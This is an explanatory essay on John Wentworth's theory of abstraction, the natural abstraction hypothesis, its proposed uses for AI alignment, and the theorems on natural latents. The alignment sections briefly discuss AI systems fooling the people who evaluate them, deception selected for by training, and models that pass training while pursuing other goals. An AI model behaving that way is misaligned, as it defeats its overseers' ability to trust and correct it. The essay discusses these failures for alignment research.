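# John Wentworth's Abstraction Sequence and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis

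## The 2020 sequence: abstraction as information relevant at a distance

John Wentworth is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Between 6 December 2019 and 24 June 2020 he posted *Abstraction 2020*, a sequence of 26 essays, on the discussion forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. In *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan introduced him as an independent researcher who works on formalizing abstraction. That means describing mathematically what happens when someone treats a roomful of molecules as "a gas", or a mass of transistors as a device that adds numbers. For Wentworth, an abstraction is a summary of a system that discards most of the detail and keeps the information that still matters far from that system. In 2021 he built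 the natural abstraction hypothesis on this idea, proposing that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries.

The sequence aims at a theory of abstraction for embedded agents, which are part of the world they model. A person is an embedded agent, unlike a chess program that looks at the board from outside. Wentworth explained why such agents need abstraction in an earlier post, *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*. An embedded agent's model is physically smaller than the world, so it has to leave things out, just as a paper map of New York can't show every atom in the streets. But the agent still has to predict and plan with what remains.

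Wentworth describes most of the posts as a log of work in progress. The exception is *Public Static: What is Abstraction?* (June 2020), which he wrote as the presentable version. It builds up the definition in stages.

### Some probability

P[Y | X] denotes the probabilities one gives to Y after learning X. Two variables are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds for someone who already knows the third. For example, two thermometers in a room show similar readings, so each helps to predict the other. But for someone who already knows the room's true temperature, the error of one thermometer doesn't help to predict the error of the other. If a model uses the temperature to explain the readings but the temperature is not directly observed, it is a latent variable in that model.

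Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is minus the sum of p × log₂ p over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. The mutual information between X and Y is how much learning X reduces the entropy of Y on average. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

### From queries to distance

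Wentworth's first attempt at a definition, carried over from the opening post, *What is Abstraction?*, starts with a detailed low-level model and a set of queries about it. The abstract model keeps exactly the information relevant to those queries. For a gas, the low-level model covers every molecule and the forces between them, and the queries concern macroscopic measurements such as pressure. Near equilibrium, the temperature, number of particles and container volume are enough to answer them.

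This works for the gas because the queries there are a sensible set that someone could write down beforehand, but the definition doesn't require that. Suppose somebody summarizes New York by listing the third letter of every street name. The list is useless for getting around, but it contains the answer to every query about third letters, so with that set of queries it passes as an abstraction of the city. Wentworth saw the problem in two of his own examples, a street map and the sentence "I am going to play tennis", where he had defined the queries as whatever the summary happened to be informative about, which would let anything count as a map of anything.

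So he replaced the hand-picked queries with a general rule about where the questions come from. Let X be the part of the world to summarize, and let Z be the variables near it, through which X affects everything else. These are noisy, and they wipe out most of the fine detail in X before it gets any further. Let Y be any set of variables beyond them. A summary f(X) is an abstraction of X if

P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)] for every far-away Y.

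Someone who knows only the summary f(X) predicts distant things as well as someone who knows everything about X. On a computer chip, X might be the exact voltages in a small patch of circuitry, and f(X) the pattern of zeros and ones they represent. Voltages of 0.01 and 0.02 both count as a logical zero, and the difference between them no longer matters a few microns away. When a user types "4+3", the screen shows 7 with either voltage.

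The equation has a trivial solution, f(X) = X, since this summary keeps all the information in X. The interesting question is how small f(X) can be, which depends on how much information the noise destroys.

The loss is easy to compute for a chain of relays. Suppose the original message is a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each relay flips the bit with probability 0.1 before passing it on. After one step, the received bit matches the original with probability 0.9. This leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the original, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. After n steps, the probability that the received bit differs from the original is (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2, which approaches one half as n grows.

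| Steps | Chance the bit is wrong | Information about the noisy bit | Information about a bit copied without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.32 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.008 bits | 1 bit |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.0001 bits | 1 bit |

Now let X consist of two bits, one that travels down the noisy chain and one that every relay copies perfectly. Ten steps away, X carries 1.008 bits of information about what arrives, and the copied bit alone carries 1, so taking f(X) to be the copied bit loses only 0.008 bits. One step away, the same summary loses half a bit. The equation fails at every finite distance because the summary always loses some information, and Wentworth acknowledges that most abstractions outside mathematics are approximate.

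His post *Noise Simplifies* gives a more extreme example. Suppose you have a long list of random whole numbers from 1 to 10 and want to know whether their sum is even or odd. If a single number is missing, the others don't help. A reader objected that the example was specially chosen. If the numbers are drawn from 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 instead, a missing number is even five times out of six, so the known numbers still help a lot. That is true when one number is missing, but when ten are missing, the chance that they add up to an even number is about 0.509, and the known numbers are again nearly worthless. The arithmetic is the same as for the relays, with each odd number acting as a flip. The objection therefore changes how much noise it takes to erase the signal, but large systems usually have enough noise to do so.

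### Whole systems

A model of the world has many parts, and one wants to summarize all of them at once. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be parts that are all far from one another, with summaries f₁(X₁), …, fₙ(Xₙ). *Public Static* shows that the far-away condition then implies

P[X₁, …, Xₙ | all the summaries] = P[X₁ | f₁(X₁)] × … × P[Xₙ | fₙ(Xₙ)].

That is, far-apart parts are independent given their summaries. Once someone knows f₁(X₁), the remaining detail of X₁ has no bearing on the other parts, so the factor for X₁ splits off. The same argument then applies to X₂, and then to each remaining part in turn.

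For two distant patches of circuitry, this means that the exact voltages in one are unrelated to the exact voltages in the other once the digital values are known. Similarly, two well-separated regions of a gas are connected only through quantities such as density and temperature, not through the positions of individual molecules. Wentworth found this version the most useful starting point for his thinking. It lets a modeler work with one part in full detail while keeping only a summary of every distant part.

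### Interventions

An agent that acts needs to predict the effects of its actions as well as what it will observe. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Causal models write do(X = x) for setting X to x, as opposed to observing that X equals x. The causal version of abstraction requires the summary to also predict how such interventions affect far-away variables, so two settings of X with the same summary must have the same distant effects.

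*Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the March 2020 post in which Wentworth first set out this idea, illustrates it with a road trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Someone planning the Los Angeles end needs to know which highway the car will take and roughly when it will arrive. Any route through the Bay Area that gets the car onto that highway by noon will do, and the driver can work out the details later.

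The condition is too strong for much of physics if it has to hold for every possible intervention. A fluid model divides space into small cells and tracks the mass and momentum in each. Pushing all the molecules of a cell into one corner would leave those totals unchanged but ruin the model's predictions. Wentworth instead interprets "set the cell to this density" as drawing a random molecular arrangement from those compatible with that density, which makes such extreme arrangements very unlikely.

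The sequence reviews Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), which asks when one causal model is an abstraction of another. The paper uses a function τ that maps each detailed state to a coarse one. Intervening in the detailed model and then applying τ must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model. In their example, 99 voters are divided into three groups of 33, and the coarse model keeps only the number of votes in each group. Campaign advertisements must then change the group totals identically in both models.

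Beckers and Halpern show that an earlier definition of this type is so permissive that two unrelated models can each count as an abstraction of the other. They tighten it by having τ determine how interventions translate. They call an abstraction "strong" if every intervention on the coarse model has a counterpart on the detailed one, and "constructive" if, in addition, each coarse variable comes from its own separate block of detailed variables. Wentworth's system version has the constructive form, since each summary depends on only one part. Unlike Beckers and Halpern, he uses a notion of distance, and his summaries have to work only for variables that are far apart.

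They also conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, under minor technical conditions. Wentworth doubted this in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* and gave fluids as a counterexample, because the particles in a given patch of fluid keep changing. He later withdrew the example in the comments because the fluid model did not satisfy their definition, which made him think the definition covers less than he had supposed. He replaced it with a model in which one variable scrambles the order of several others, but he could not rule out that a different τ would make it constructive. Englberger and Dhami (2025) later described strong abstractions that are not constructive in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, so his doubt looks right even though his first argument for it was wrong.

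The failure in the fluid example is a good reason to want an approximate theory. *Approximate Causal Abstractions*, a follow-up to Beckers and Halpern's paper, provides one. In AI, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) makes this line of work the foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find intelligible algorithms inside neural networks.

Programming and mathematics are the easy case because there are no noisy variables in between, so the equation holds exactly. Code outside a function depends on the function's inputs and outputs, not on its internal variables. A theorem about groups holds for any object that satisfies the group axioms, whatever else is true of it. Wentworth treats both as the special case in which Z is empty and everything outside the object counts as far away.

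### Leaks, and who decides what is far

The boundary does not always hold in real computers. Ordinary memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and a program that repeatedly reads one row of memory can disturb the charge in the next row until a bit flips. Attackers have used this effect, called row hammer, to break into systems. A reader of *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* raised the example and was unsure how the definition was supposed to handle it.

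Wentworth's general view of leaks, from his discussion of software, is that anything that accesses an object's internal details is thereby "close to" it, so the abstraction isn't guaranteed to hold there. This covers the neighboring row of memory, but not the later effects of the flipped bit, which can change what a program does on the other side of the world. Counting those effects as "close" would bring back the old problem with queries, since a summary can never fail if every failure counts as nearby.

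A better reply uses the definition itself. Wentworth averages over the *likely* voltages of nearby wires, and row hammer is so rare in ordinary use that zeros and ones remain an excellent summary. An attacker deliberately produces an unlikely pattern. Zeros and ones are not a sufficient summary under such interventions, and one would have to add something like a count of how often the program has read each row since the chip last refreshed it. So the definition can be applied correctly to row hammer, but only by someone who already knows the physics, and it would not have helped a chip designer foresee the attack.

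In the March 2020 post, the choice of which variables count as nearby is an input that may vary with the application. Wentworth gave a firmer account of what counts as far away on AXRP in 2022. He treated the world as a graph of causes and effects, with X surrounded by a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which everything inside must act to affect anything outside. Another blanket surrounds that one, and so on, and moving farther from X means crossing more of them. Filan pointed out that the blankets can be packed tightly or loosely, so they give no unit of distance. Wentworth agreed; the theory concerns what information survives in the limit, as the number of blankets crossed grows.

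Filan also imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the residents' heart rates. A blanket drawn along one beam captures different information from a blanket drawn along the other, so no single summary of the house is right in every direction. This seems compatible with the theory, because where the information goes is a physical fact about the antennas, and observers can agree on that fact even if they disagree about what matters.

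A harder objection is that which abstractions are natural may depend on the observer's goals. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) suggested to Wentworth that pressure is a useful concept only because people care about large-scale patterns, and would be useless to someone who cared about one particle's exact position. Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume would be natural even then, so long as the person was predicting the particle's position from data on the same gas at a sufficiently earlier time. By the later time, the other early details no longer help. This is a strong answer for a gas, because collisions destroy that information whatever the observer wants to predict. But it assumes that someone has already divided the world into variables, and the later theorems also depend on that choice.

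## The natural abstraction hypothesis and its use for AI alignment

The 2020 sequence says what an abstraction is, but it leaves open whether the physical world has compact ones and whether other minds would use them too. Wentworth conjectured that the answer to both is yes in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (April 2021). He split the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself holds the information that is relevant far away.
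- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

The dimension of a system is roughly how many numbers it takes to describe it. On AXRP, Wentworth used the water bottle in front of him as an example. It contains something like 10²⁴ particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

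Abstractability and human-compatibility are empirical claims. Wentworth regarded convergence as more mathematical, and he hoped to prove theorems about which learning systems acquire which abstractions in which environments. In 2021 he wasn't yet sure what those theorems should be.

Part of the difficulty is that convergence concerns what happens inside a mind. A neural network could encrypt its input, work on the encrypted version and decrypt the answer without anyone outside noticing, so good performance doesn't guarantee shared concepts. Wentworth expected the guarantee to come from limited computing power and from the process that produces the mind, such as evolution or gradient descent (training a neural network through repeated small adjustments). He suspected that these processes favor solutions that still work when the data or the network changes a little, and that such solutions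 use natural abstractions. But he did not know exactly which minds the claim covers.

### Reasons to expect natural abstractions

Wentworth's physical argument is that chaos erases information about everything that is not conserved. When hard balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, each collision roughly doubles any error in an observer's estimate of a ball's direction. If the observer initially knows the direction to within a billionth of a radian, the error after 30 collisions is about one radian, or 57 degrees, and the ball could be heading almost anywhere. An instrument a thousand times more precise would delay this by only ten collisions. But the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, and these are the quantities in the ideal gas law.

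Filan asked how this could work if physics is deterministic, since no information would then be erased. Wentworth replied that the observer never had the information. Suppose someone can read only the first ten binary digits of a system's state. In a simple chaotic system, those ten digits depend on the first eleven digits one step earlier, on the first twelve two steps earlier, and so on. After a hundred steps, they depend on 110 digits of the starting state, and the observer knew only ten of those. A person also has far too few atoms to record the state of everything else.

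Margot Stakenborg (2026), in *An Ontology of Representations*, argues that even the gas is not such a clean case. Boltzmann's entropy, a central quantity in the theory of gases, counts the microscopic arrangements that look alike on a large scale. Classical physics allows infinitely many of these, so a physicist has to divide them into cells before counting, and the cell size is a choice. This is right about entropy, but Wentworth's summary consists of the energy, particle number and volume, which can be defined without choosing a cell size. The observer does matter in another way, because the precision of the measurements determines how soon everything else about the gas becomes unpredictable.

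Wentworth also appeals to the success of science. An early scientist who wants to know how fast a sled goes down a hill could suspect the slope, the weight, the weather, the phase of the moon or a curse on the sled. In practice, controlling perhaps a dozen variables out of billions gives a consistent speed. He thinks this holds across the sciences. But scientists may prefer problems they can make progress on, which would make their successes a biased sample. A reader of the 2021 post named the social sciences as an exception. This would be a problem for alignment because human values seem closer to what the social sciences study than to the motion of sleds.

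Wentworth's last argument is about how children learn words. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible black-and-white images of ten pixels, and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them into "apple" and "not apple". A learner who considered every way of sorting would need a label for all 1,024 images. For images of a million pixels, the learner would need 2 to the power of a million labels, whereas a baby needs one or two. Children must therefore start with a short list of candidate concepts, and Wentworth proposes that these are natural abstractions.

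The argument for a short list is convincing, but it doesn't show where the list comes from. Any two children have nearly identical brains, and the list could come from those brains, in which case an AI might not share it.

### Gaps between concepts

People don't all have the same concepts. Islanders near the equator who have never seen snow won't have a concept of it. Wentworth allows for this by claiming that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. A mind may have the concept "tree" or lack it, but no natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to "tree" and still different from it. The islanders would recognize snow as a distinct kind of thing once they saw it.

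This is important for alignment because any method of pointing at a concept is slightly off, since examples are few and descriptions are imperfect. If concepts formed a continuum, an AI could pick up a slightly different concept from the intended one, and the examples wouldn't reveal the mistake. The mistake might matter a great deal later, when a powerful AI pursued that concept in situations unlike any of the examples. If there are gaps between concepts, a slightly wrong pointer still picks out the right one, just as a chip treats 0.02 volts as a zero.

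One reader doubted the gaps and compared concepts to the colors in a compressed image. If a picture of a dog can use only 100 colors, the best 100 shift a little whenever the picture does. Concepts might shift in the same way with a mind's goals, senses and experience. Wentworth answered with a scatter plot of points in six clumps. Different algorithms place the center of each clump slightly differently, but they find six clumps, or merge them into three or two. They don't produce a continuous range of answers between six clumps and one.

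This reply supports a weaker claim than alignment may need. The centers still vary continuously, so two minds can have slightly different versions of the "same" concept, and whether that is harmless depends on how strongly the AI optimizes. Another reader pointed out that some data can be divided well in more than one way. An L-shaped region, for example, splits into two rectangles in two ways. These options are discrete, but the data don't determine which one a mind will pick.

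Fuzzy edges between categories are less of a problem. When Filan brought up whales, which people once classed as fish, Wentworth said that a whale lies near the edge of the fish cluster and also belongs with the mammals. One can describe the average fish and the main ways fish vary without deciding whether whales count as fish.

### What people value

The argument for using natural abstractions in alignment starts from the claim that human values are about the world, including parts of it that people never see. Wentworth made this point in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), where he called the problem "the primary conceptual barrier to alignment right now". Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If one world contains a genocide in an obscure place and the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world as highly as the others. If a few worlds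 get low rankings because their pictures include news photographs of mass graves, the AI may learn that people want genocides kept out of the news.

Wentworth's simplified model of a person is an agent who chooses the action a that maximizes

E[u(X) | do(A = a)],

the expected value of a utility function u, which scores how good an outcome is. X stands for all the variables in the person's model of the world. Most of them are latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which the person infers from sights and sounds. The expectation is the person's own estimate. An AI that maximizes this estimate can succeed by fooling the person, as in the genocide example.

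To maximize u itself, the AI has to know what the variables in X correspond to outside the person's head. Some may correspond to nothing, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts. If the AI adopts the person's model of the world, it also adopts that model's mistakes, but a better model may not include the things the person cares about. Observing the person's choices isn't enough either, because people value the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, and those choices don't show that they value it.

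Natural abstractions would solve this problem for concepts that correspond to real patterns, which is the only part that can be solved. Trees occur all over the Earth, and an observer can learn about others by examining one, so an AI with a very different model of the world could find the same pattern. Ghosts would still have no counterpart in the AI's model. In 2025, Wentworth's research produced a theorem giving conditions under which one mind's latent variables translate into another's.

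### Whether an AI would share human concepts

An AI could predict the world perfectly and still lack usable concepts. In *Alignment By Default* (August 2020), Wentworth imagined a simulation of every molecule in a forest. The simulation would include the trees, but no variable would stand for "tree", and someone would have to work out which molecules belong to one. By contrast, researchers have found neural networks in which a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, responds to trees, although nobody designed it to. Wentworth attributes this to the fact that a network, like any embedded agent, has to summarize, and the natural abstraction is the summary that works for the largest number of distant things. An agent that wants to affect distant things needs the same summary, because its influence travels through the same channels.

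Concepts differ between cultures and professions, which counts against the hypothesis. Traditional Polynesian navigators kept track of a voyage by imagining a reference island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, even though it was sometimes imaginary. If people with almost identical brains can misunderstand each other's concepts, an AI's concepts could be far stranger to us. One reader therefore distinguished a "useful" version of the hypothesis, in which the world contains many good abstractions, from a "unique" version, in which humans and AI systems both end up with the one natural set. The sled and gas examples support the useful version, but alignment becomes much easier only if the unique version is true.

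Wentworth replied that needs and experience determine which of the available abstractions a mind picks, but not which ones are available. An alien that doesn't care about anything on Earth's surface would have no concept of trees, just like an alien that has never observed Earth. He also gives this general answer to Soto's objection about pressure and the observer's goals.

The reply fits the navigators, whose concepts other people can learn with some effort. It also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since any unfamiliar concept can count as one more member of the set. The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be two capable minds whose concepts nearly match but never fully do. An AI that could learn a human concept may also not have learned it, in which case researchers could not find that concept inside the AI.

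Alfred Harwood went further in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024). He argued that two systems share abstractions mostly because they are similar, for example in their senses or goals, and not because of a fact about the world. The argument from word learning doesn't rule this out. But similar senses can't be the whole explanation. People cannot see radio waves or infrared light, yet they now have concepts of both because these help predict other things. A sufficiently capable bat, or a sufficiently capable machine with different sensors, could presumably form the concept of an apple just as indirectly.

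For present AI systems, Stakenborg offers a more ordinary explanation of why they resemble each other and us. They learn from photographs that people took and text that people wrote, so they pick up the categories people use. Even satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed to answer their own questions. She adds that physics may not provide a single set of concepts to converge on. Ray optics works at large scales and wave optics at small ones, but near a focus, where rays bunch together, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, and physicists need concepts that neither theory supplies on its own. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, also question the proposal that all sufficiently capable systems converge on universal representations. (An animal's *Umwelt* is the world as that animal perceives it.)

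If Stakenborg is right, an AI that learns from human data may still have human concepts, which is all that some alignment plans require. But we would lose the assurance that AI systems will still have those concepts when training changes, for example when they learn mostly from their own experiments. Her argument doesn't rule out Wentworth's explanation, since photographs contain trees partly because the world contains trees. Distinguishing the two explanations would require minds with very different sources of data.

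### Whether values are among the natural abstractions

An AI could share our concept of trees and still have no good concept of what people value. Human values look like accidents that helped our ancestors reproduce. A reader of the 2021 post contrasted "tree", which depends mostly on trees, with "justice", which depends on human social instincts and a long evolutionary history. An AI that studied only the situations people call just or unjust might never arrive at the same concept.

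Wentworth answers that accidents become natural abstractions when they occur in many copies. If the Earth were destroyed and a single tree survived, most of its DNA sequence would carry no information about anything far away. With billions of related trees, the sequence in one is informative about all the others. "Tree" is therefore a natural abstraction, even though trees are as much a product of evolutionary accident as people are. He expects "human" to be one too, and thinks values are part of the information summarized by "human", roughly as branching patterns are part of the information summarized by "tree". In *Alignment By Default* he gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems that learn by prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

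This works best for the instincts that nearly everyone shares. Where people disagree about justice, one person's view is a weaker guide to another's. Wentworth accepted this in a later clarification. He was at least 85% confident that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions, but less confident that the values themselves are, mainly because cultures differ. This distinction matters because an AI could understand people, freedom and suffering as well as anyone and still have no single internal variable for how to trade them off.

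### Aiming the AI

*Alignment By Default* considers what happens if developers continue with their current approach. They first train a model to predict large amounts of data, and, if all goes well, it acquires a simple representation of human values. They then train it further on feedback about what people want. This feedback is only a proxy for human values, because people reward what looks good to them. Wentworth hoped the feedback would be good enough to single out human values among the concepts the model already has, but too noisy for the model to learn how people produce it. The easiest way for the model to score well would then be to use its concept of human values. He acknowledged that there may be no level of feedback quality that meets both conditions.

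He put the chance of success at this step at 10–20%, assuming the model has the simple representation. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it does gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%, which he halved for the long run. He was therefore much less confident in the step from having the concept to pursuing it than in the natural abstraction hypothesis itself. The failure he most expected was deception, not necessarily intentional, because developers who keep the systems that seem to behave well are selecting for the appearance of good behavior.

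Readers raised further objections to the training step. Some argued that a model that predicts people well will also have concepts of what various groups *say* about values, and that these should match the feedback better than the values themselves do. Others pointed out that a model can have an accurate concept of what its trainers want without adopting it as a goal, and can use that knowledge to pass the training. Wentworth had argued that a model with the right concept available has little reason to end up pursuing a rough approximation of it. This reasonably answers the worry about approximations, but it doesn't address the case of a model that understands the goal perfectly and pursues something else.

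Two years later, Wentworth proposed a way to skip the feedback in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (August 2022). The proposal assumes that the AI has an internal concept of some suitable target, such as human values or what the user intends, and a general-purpose search process that takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. Researchers would use interpretability tools to find both, then rewire the search to aim at the concept. He called this "Just Retarget the Search". If it worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, which is the risk that training produces an AI with a different goal from the one the trainers rewarded. Somebody would still have to choose the target, and he guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's internal concepts than "human values".

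Much of the discussion under that post was about whether such a search process exists. One critic noted that an AI that can perform only 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It has to use rules of thumb to choose which plans to consider, and those rules may be specific to its old goal. A chess program's tables of winning endgames, for instance, are useless if its new goal is to have as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a helpful guide to any destination.

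He also gave the example of a colleague whose job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad by Christmas. People can evidently redirect their problem-solving toward almost anything. The critic came to accept that an AI could be built this way, but still expected real systems to depend more on specialized skills. The colleague's job shows that a mind can take on new goals, but the plan also requires a distinct search process that researchers can locate and rewire.

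Even if the search finds the concept, it may not be precise enough to use. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) raises the possibility that an AI's concepts corresponding to what we care about are very fuzzy, because its training never required sharper ones. This could be true even if a weak version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. For a related reason, Wentworth did not consider retargeting robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

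In *Why I'm not working on {debate, RRM, ELK, natural abstractions}* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues that the agenda misses the main bottleneck. Several problems remain after researchers have found a good concept. A young AI may act before it has learned the concept. A more capable AI may think of plans that lead to situations where the concept no longer has a clear meaning. And its intentions may be harder to read than its concept of a tree, because researchers can't bring them out just by showing it a picture.

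## The theorems: from the Telephone Theorem to natural latents

The 2020 definition specifies what a summary must do, but not what such summaries look like or how to find them. Wentworth's first general answer was *The Telephone Theorem* (August 2021), named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line.

### The Telephone Theorem

M₀ is the original message, and M₁, M₂, … are what the successive players hear. Each player's version depends on the earlier ones only through the version just before it. In a physical system, nested Markov blankets take the place of the players. These blankets might be layers of air between a hot toaster and a distant thermometer, or snapshots of a gas at successive times.

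No player can know more about the original message than the previous player did, so the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ never rises as n grows. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Near the limit, each step loses almost nothing, so whatever survives a long chain passes through nearly all the later steps almost perfectly. The limit is zero for the noisy relays in the 2020 example and one bit for the perfectly copied bit.

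The other half of the theorem concerns what kind of information can pass through a step without loss. Suppose Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ contain exactly the same information about M₀. Someone who knows Mₙ learns nothing more about M₀ from Mₙ₊₁, because the message got there through Mₙ. And since the step lost nothing, someone who knows Mₙ₊₁ learns nothing more from Mₙ. So, for any two values that can occur together,

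P[M₀ | Mₙ] = P[M₀ | Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁] = P[M₀ | Mₙ₊₁].

The left side depends only on Mₙ and the right side only on Mₙ₊₁, so one can compute the quantity from either. Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. In a gas, conserved quantities such as energy provide the constraints.

The equality only has to hold in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two copies of a piece of string, each with a random error of about a millimeter, then throws the original away and cuts two copies of each copy, and so on. No two strings ever match exactly. But the tenth generation has 1,024 strings, and their cutting errors nearly cancel in the average, so by then the average length barely changes from one generation to the next. Even after infinitely many generations, it is typically only about a millimeter from the original length.

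In a comment he called uncharitable, Leon Lang wrote that the quantity that survives is just the conditional distribution P[M₀ | Mₙ], so the theorem amounts to the fact that these distributions eventually stop changing. Lang later gave a careful proof for finite variables in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, and *Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Erik Jenner, Lang and Lawrence Chan, covers continuous variables too. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the summary is small. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the theorem still holds and the summary is the whole message. Abstractability, the claim that the summaries have few dimensions, therefore needs separate evidence.

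### Redundant information

The Telephone Theorem can give a different summary for each sequence of blankets, as in Filan's house with two antennas. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (February 2022), Wentworth tried to remove this dependence. His procedure repeatedly picks one of many variables at random, discards its value, and draws a new one from its distribution given all the others. The information about the starting values that survives many repetitions is redundant information. If the variables describe small patches of a spinning gear, the gear's speed survives because it can always be worked out from the remaining patches, but the rattling of individual atoms is lost. Wentworth argued that redundant information includes everything that travels far through any sequence of blankets. However, in a finite system where every combination of values is possible, the process eventually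 erases all information about the starting values. The definition therefore needs infinitely many variables, and he left the problem of how to take the limit to a future mathematician.

He also hoped to show that the remaining details have simple distributions. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem concerns independent samples from one distribution. Suppose a fixed number of summary statistics captures everything a sample reveals about the distribution's unknown parameters, however large the sample. Then, under some technical conditions, the distribution belongs to the exponential family, which includes the normal distribution and is easy to compute with. Wentworth generalized this to systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others, allowing some exceptions to the exponential form. But his proof that the result applies to redundant information was wrong, and he told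 Jenner and colleagues that he thought the claim itself was 80% likely to be false.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents: The Math* (December 2023) introduced a framework that works with as few as two variables and needs no infinite limit. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a stricter version of it. David Lorell is Wentworth's research collaborator. A latent variable Λ is natural over two observables X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

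- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ].
- Redundancy: each observable alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Let X₁ and X₂ be the complete molecular states of two well-separated chunks of gas in a closed container at equilibrium. The temperature is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂, to a very good approximation. It satisfies redundancy because either chunk has enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of it. It satisfies mediation because, given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk give practically no information about those in the other.

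A latent can fail to be natural by containing too much or too little. The temperature together with the result of an unrelated die roll still mediates between the chunks, but neither chunk reveals the die roll. Either chunk reveals whether the gas is above 50 °C, but that fact doesn't mediate between them, because one chunk still helps to predict how hot the other is.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ mediate between X₁ and X₂, so that they are independent given Λ. Let Λ′ be a variable that can be computed from either one alone, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Suppose Λ′ could still take two values with equal probability once Λ is known. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) would be independent coin flips and would disagree half the time. But they both equal Λ′, so they never disagree. Λ′ can therefore have only one value once Λ is known.

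A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines all the others. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they differ only in their labels, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The theorem also holds approximately. The mediation error is the mutual information between X₁ and X₂ given Λ. The two redundancy errors are the entropy of Λ′ given X₁ and the entropy of Λ′ given X₂. The entropy of Λ′ given Λ is at most the sum of these three errors.

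Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is essentially whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. Let Λ′ be the median of the first batch. The second batch almost always has the same median, and someone who sees only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the median is in real doubt for only about 6% of possible biases.

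If we count each redundancy error as 0.058 bits, the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of those errors is actually zero and the bound drops to 0.058 bits. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the first bound is about three times the actual value.

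### Translating between two minds

Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the same environment, but agree on how to divide part of it into two observables, X₁ and X₂, and on the probability of every combination of values. Each uses a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Bob's can be any latent that does so. Wentworth and Lorell show that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's exactly when hers is natural. Someone who knew the value of Bob's latent could then, in principle, work out the value of hers.

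If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator, so the central theorem applies directly. For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which is odd but allowed. Someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂, so X₁ trivially mediates between the two. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition, and Alice's latent already satisfies mediation, so it is natural.

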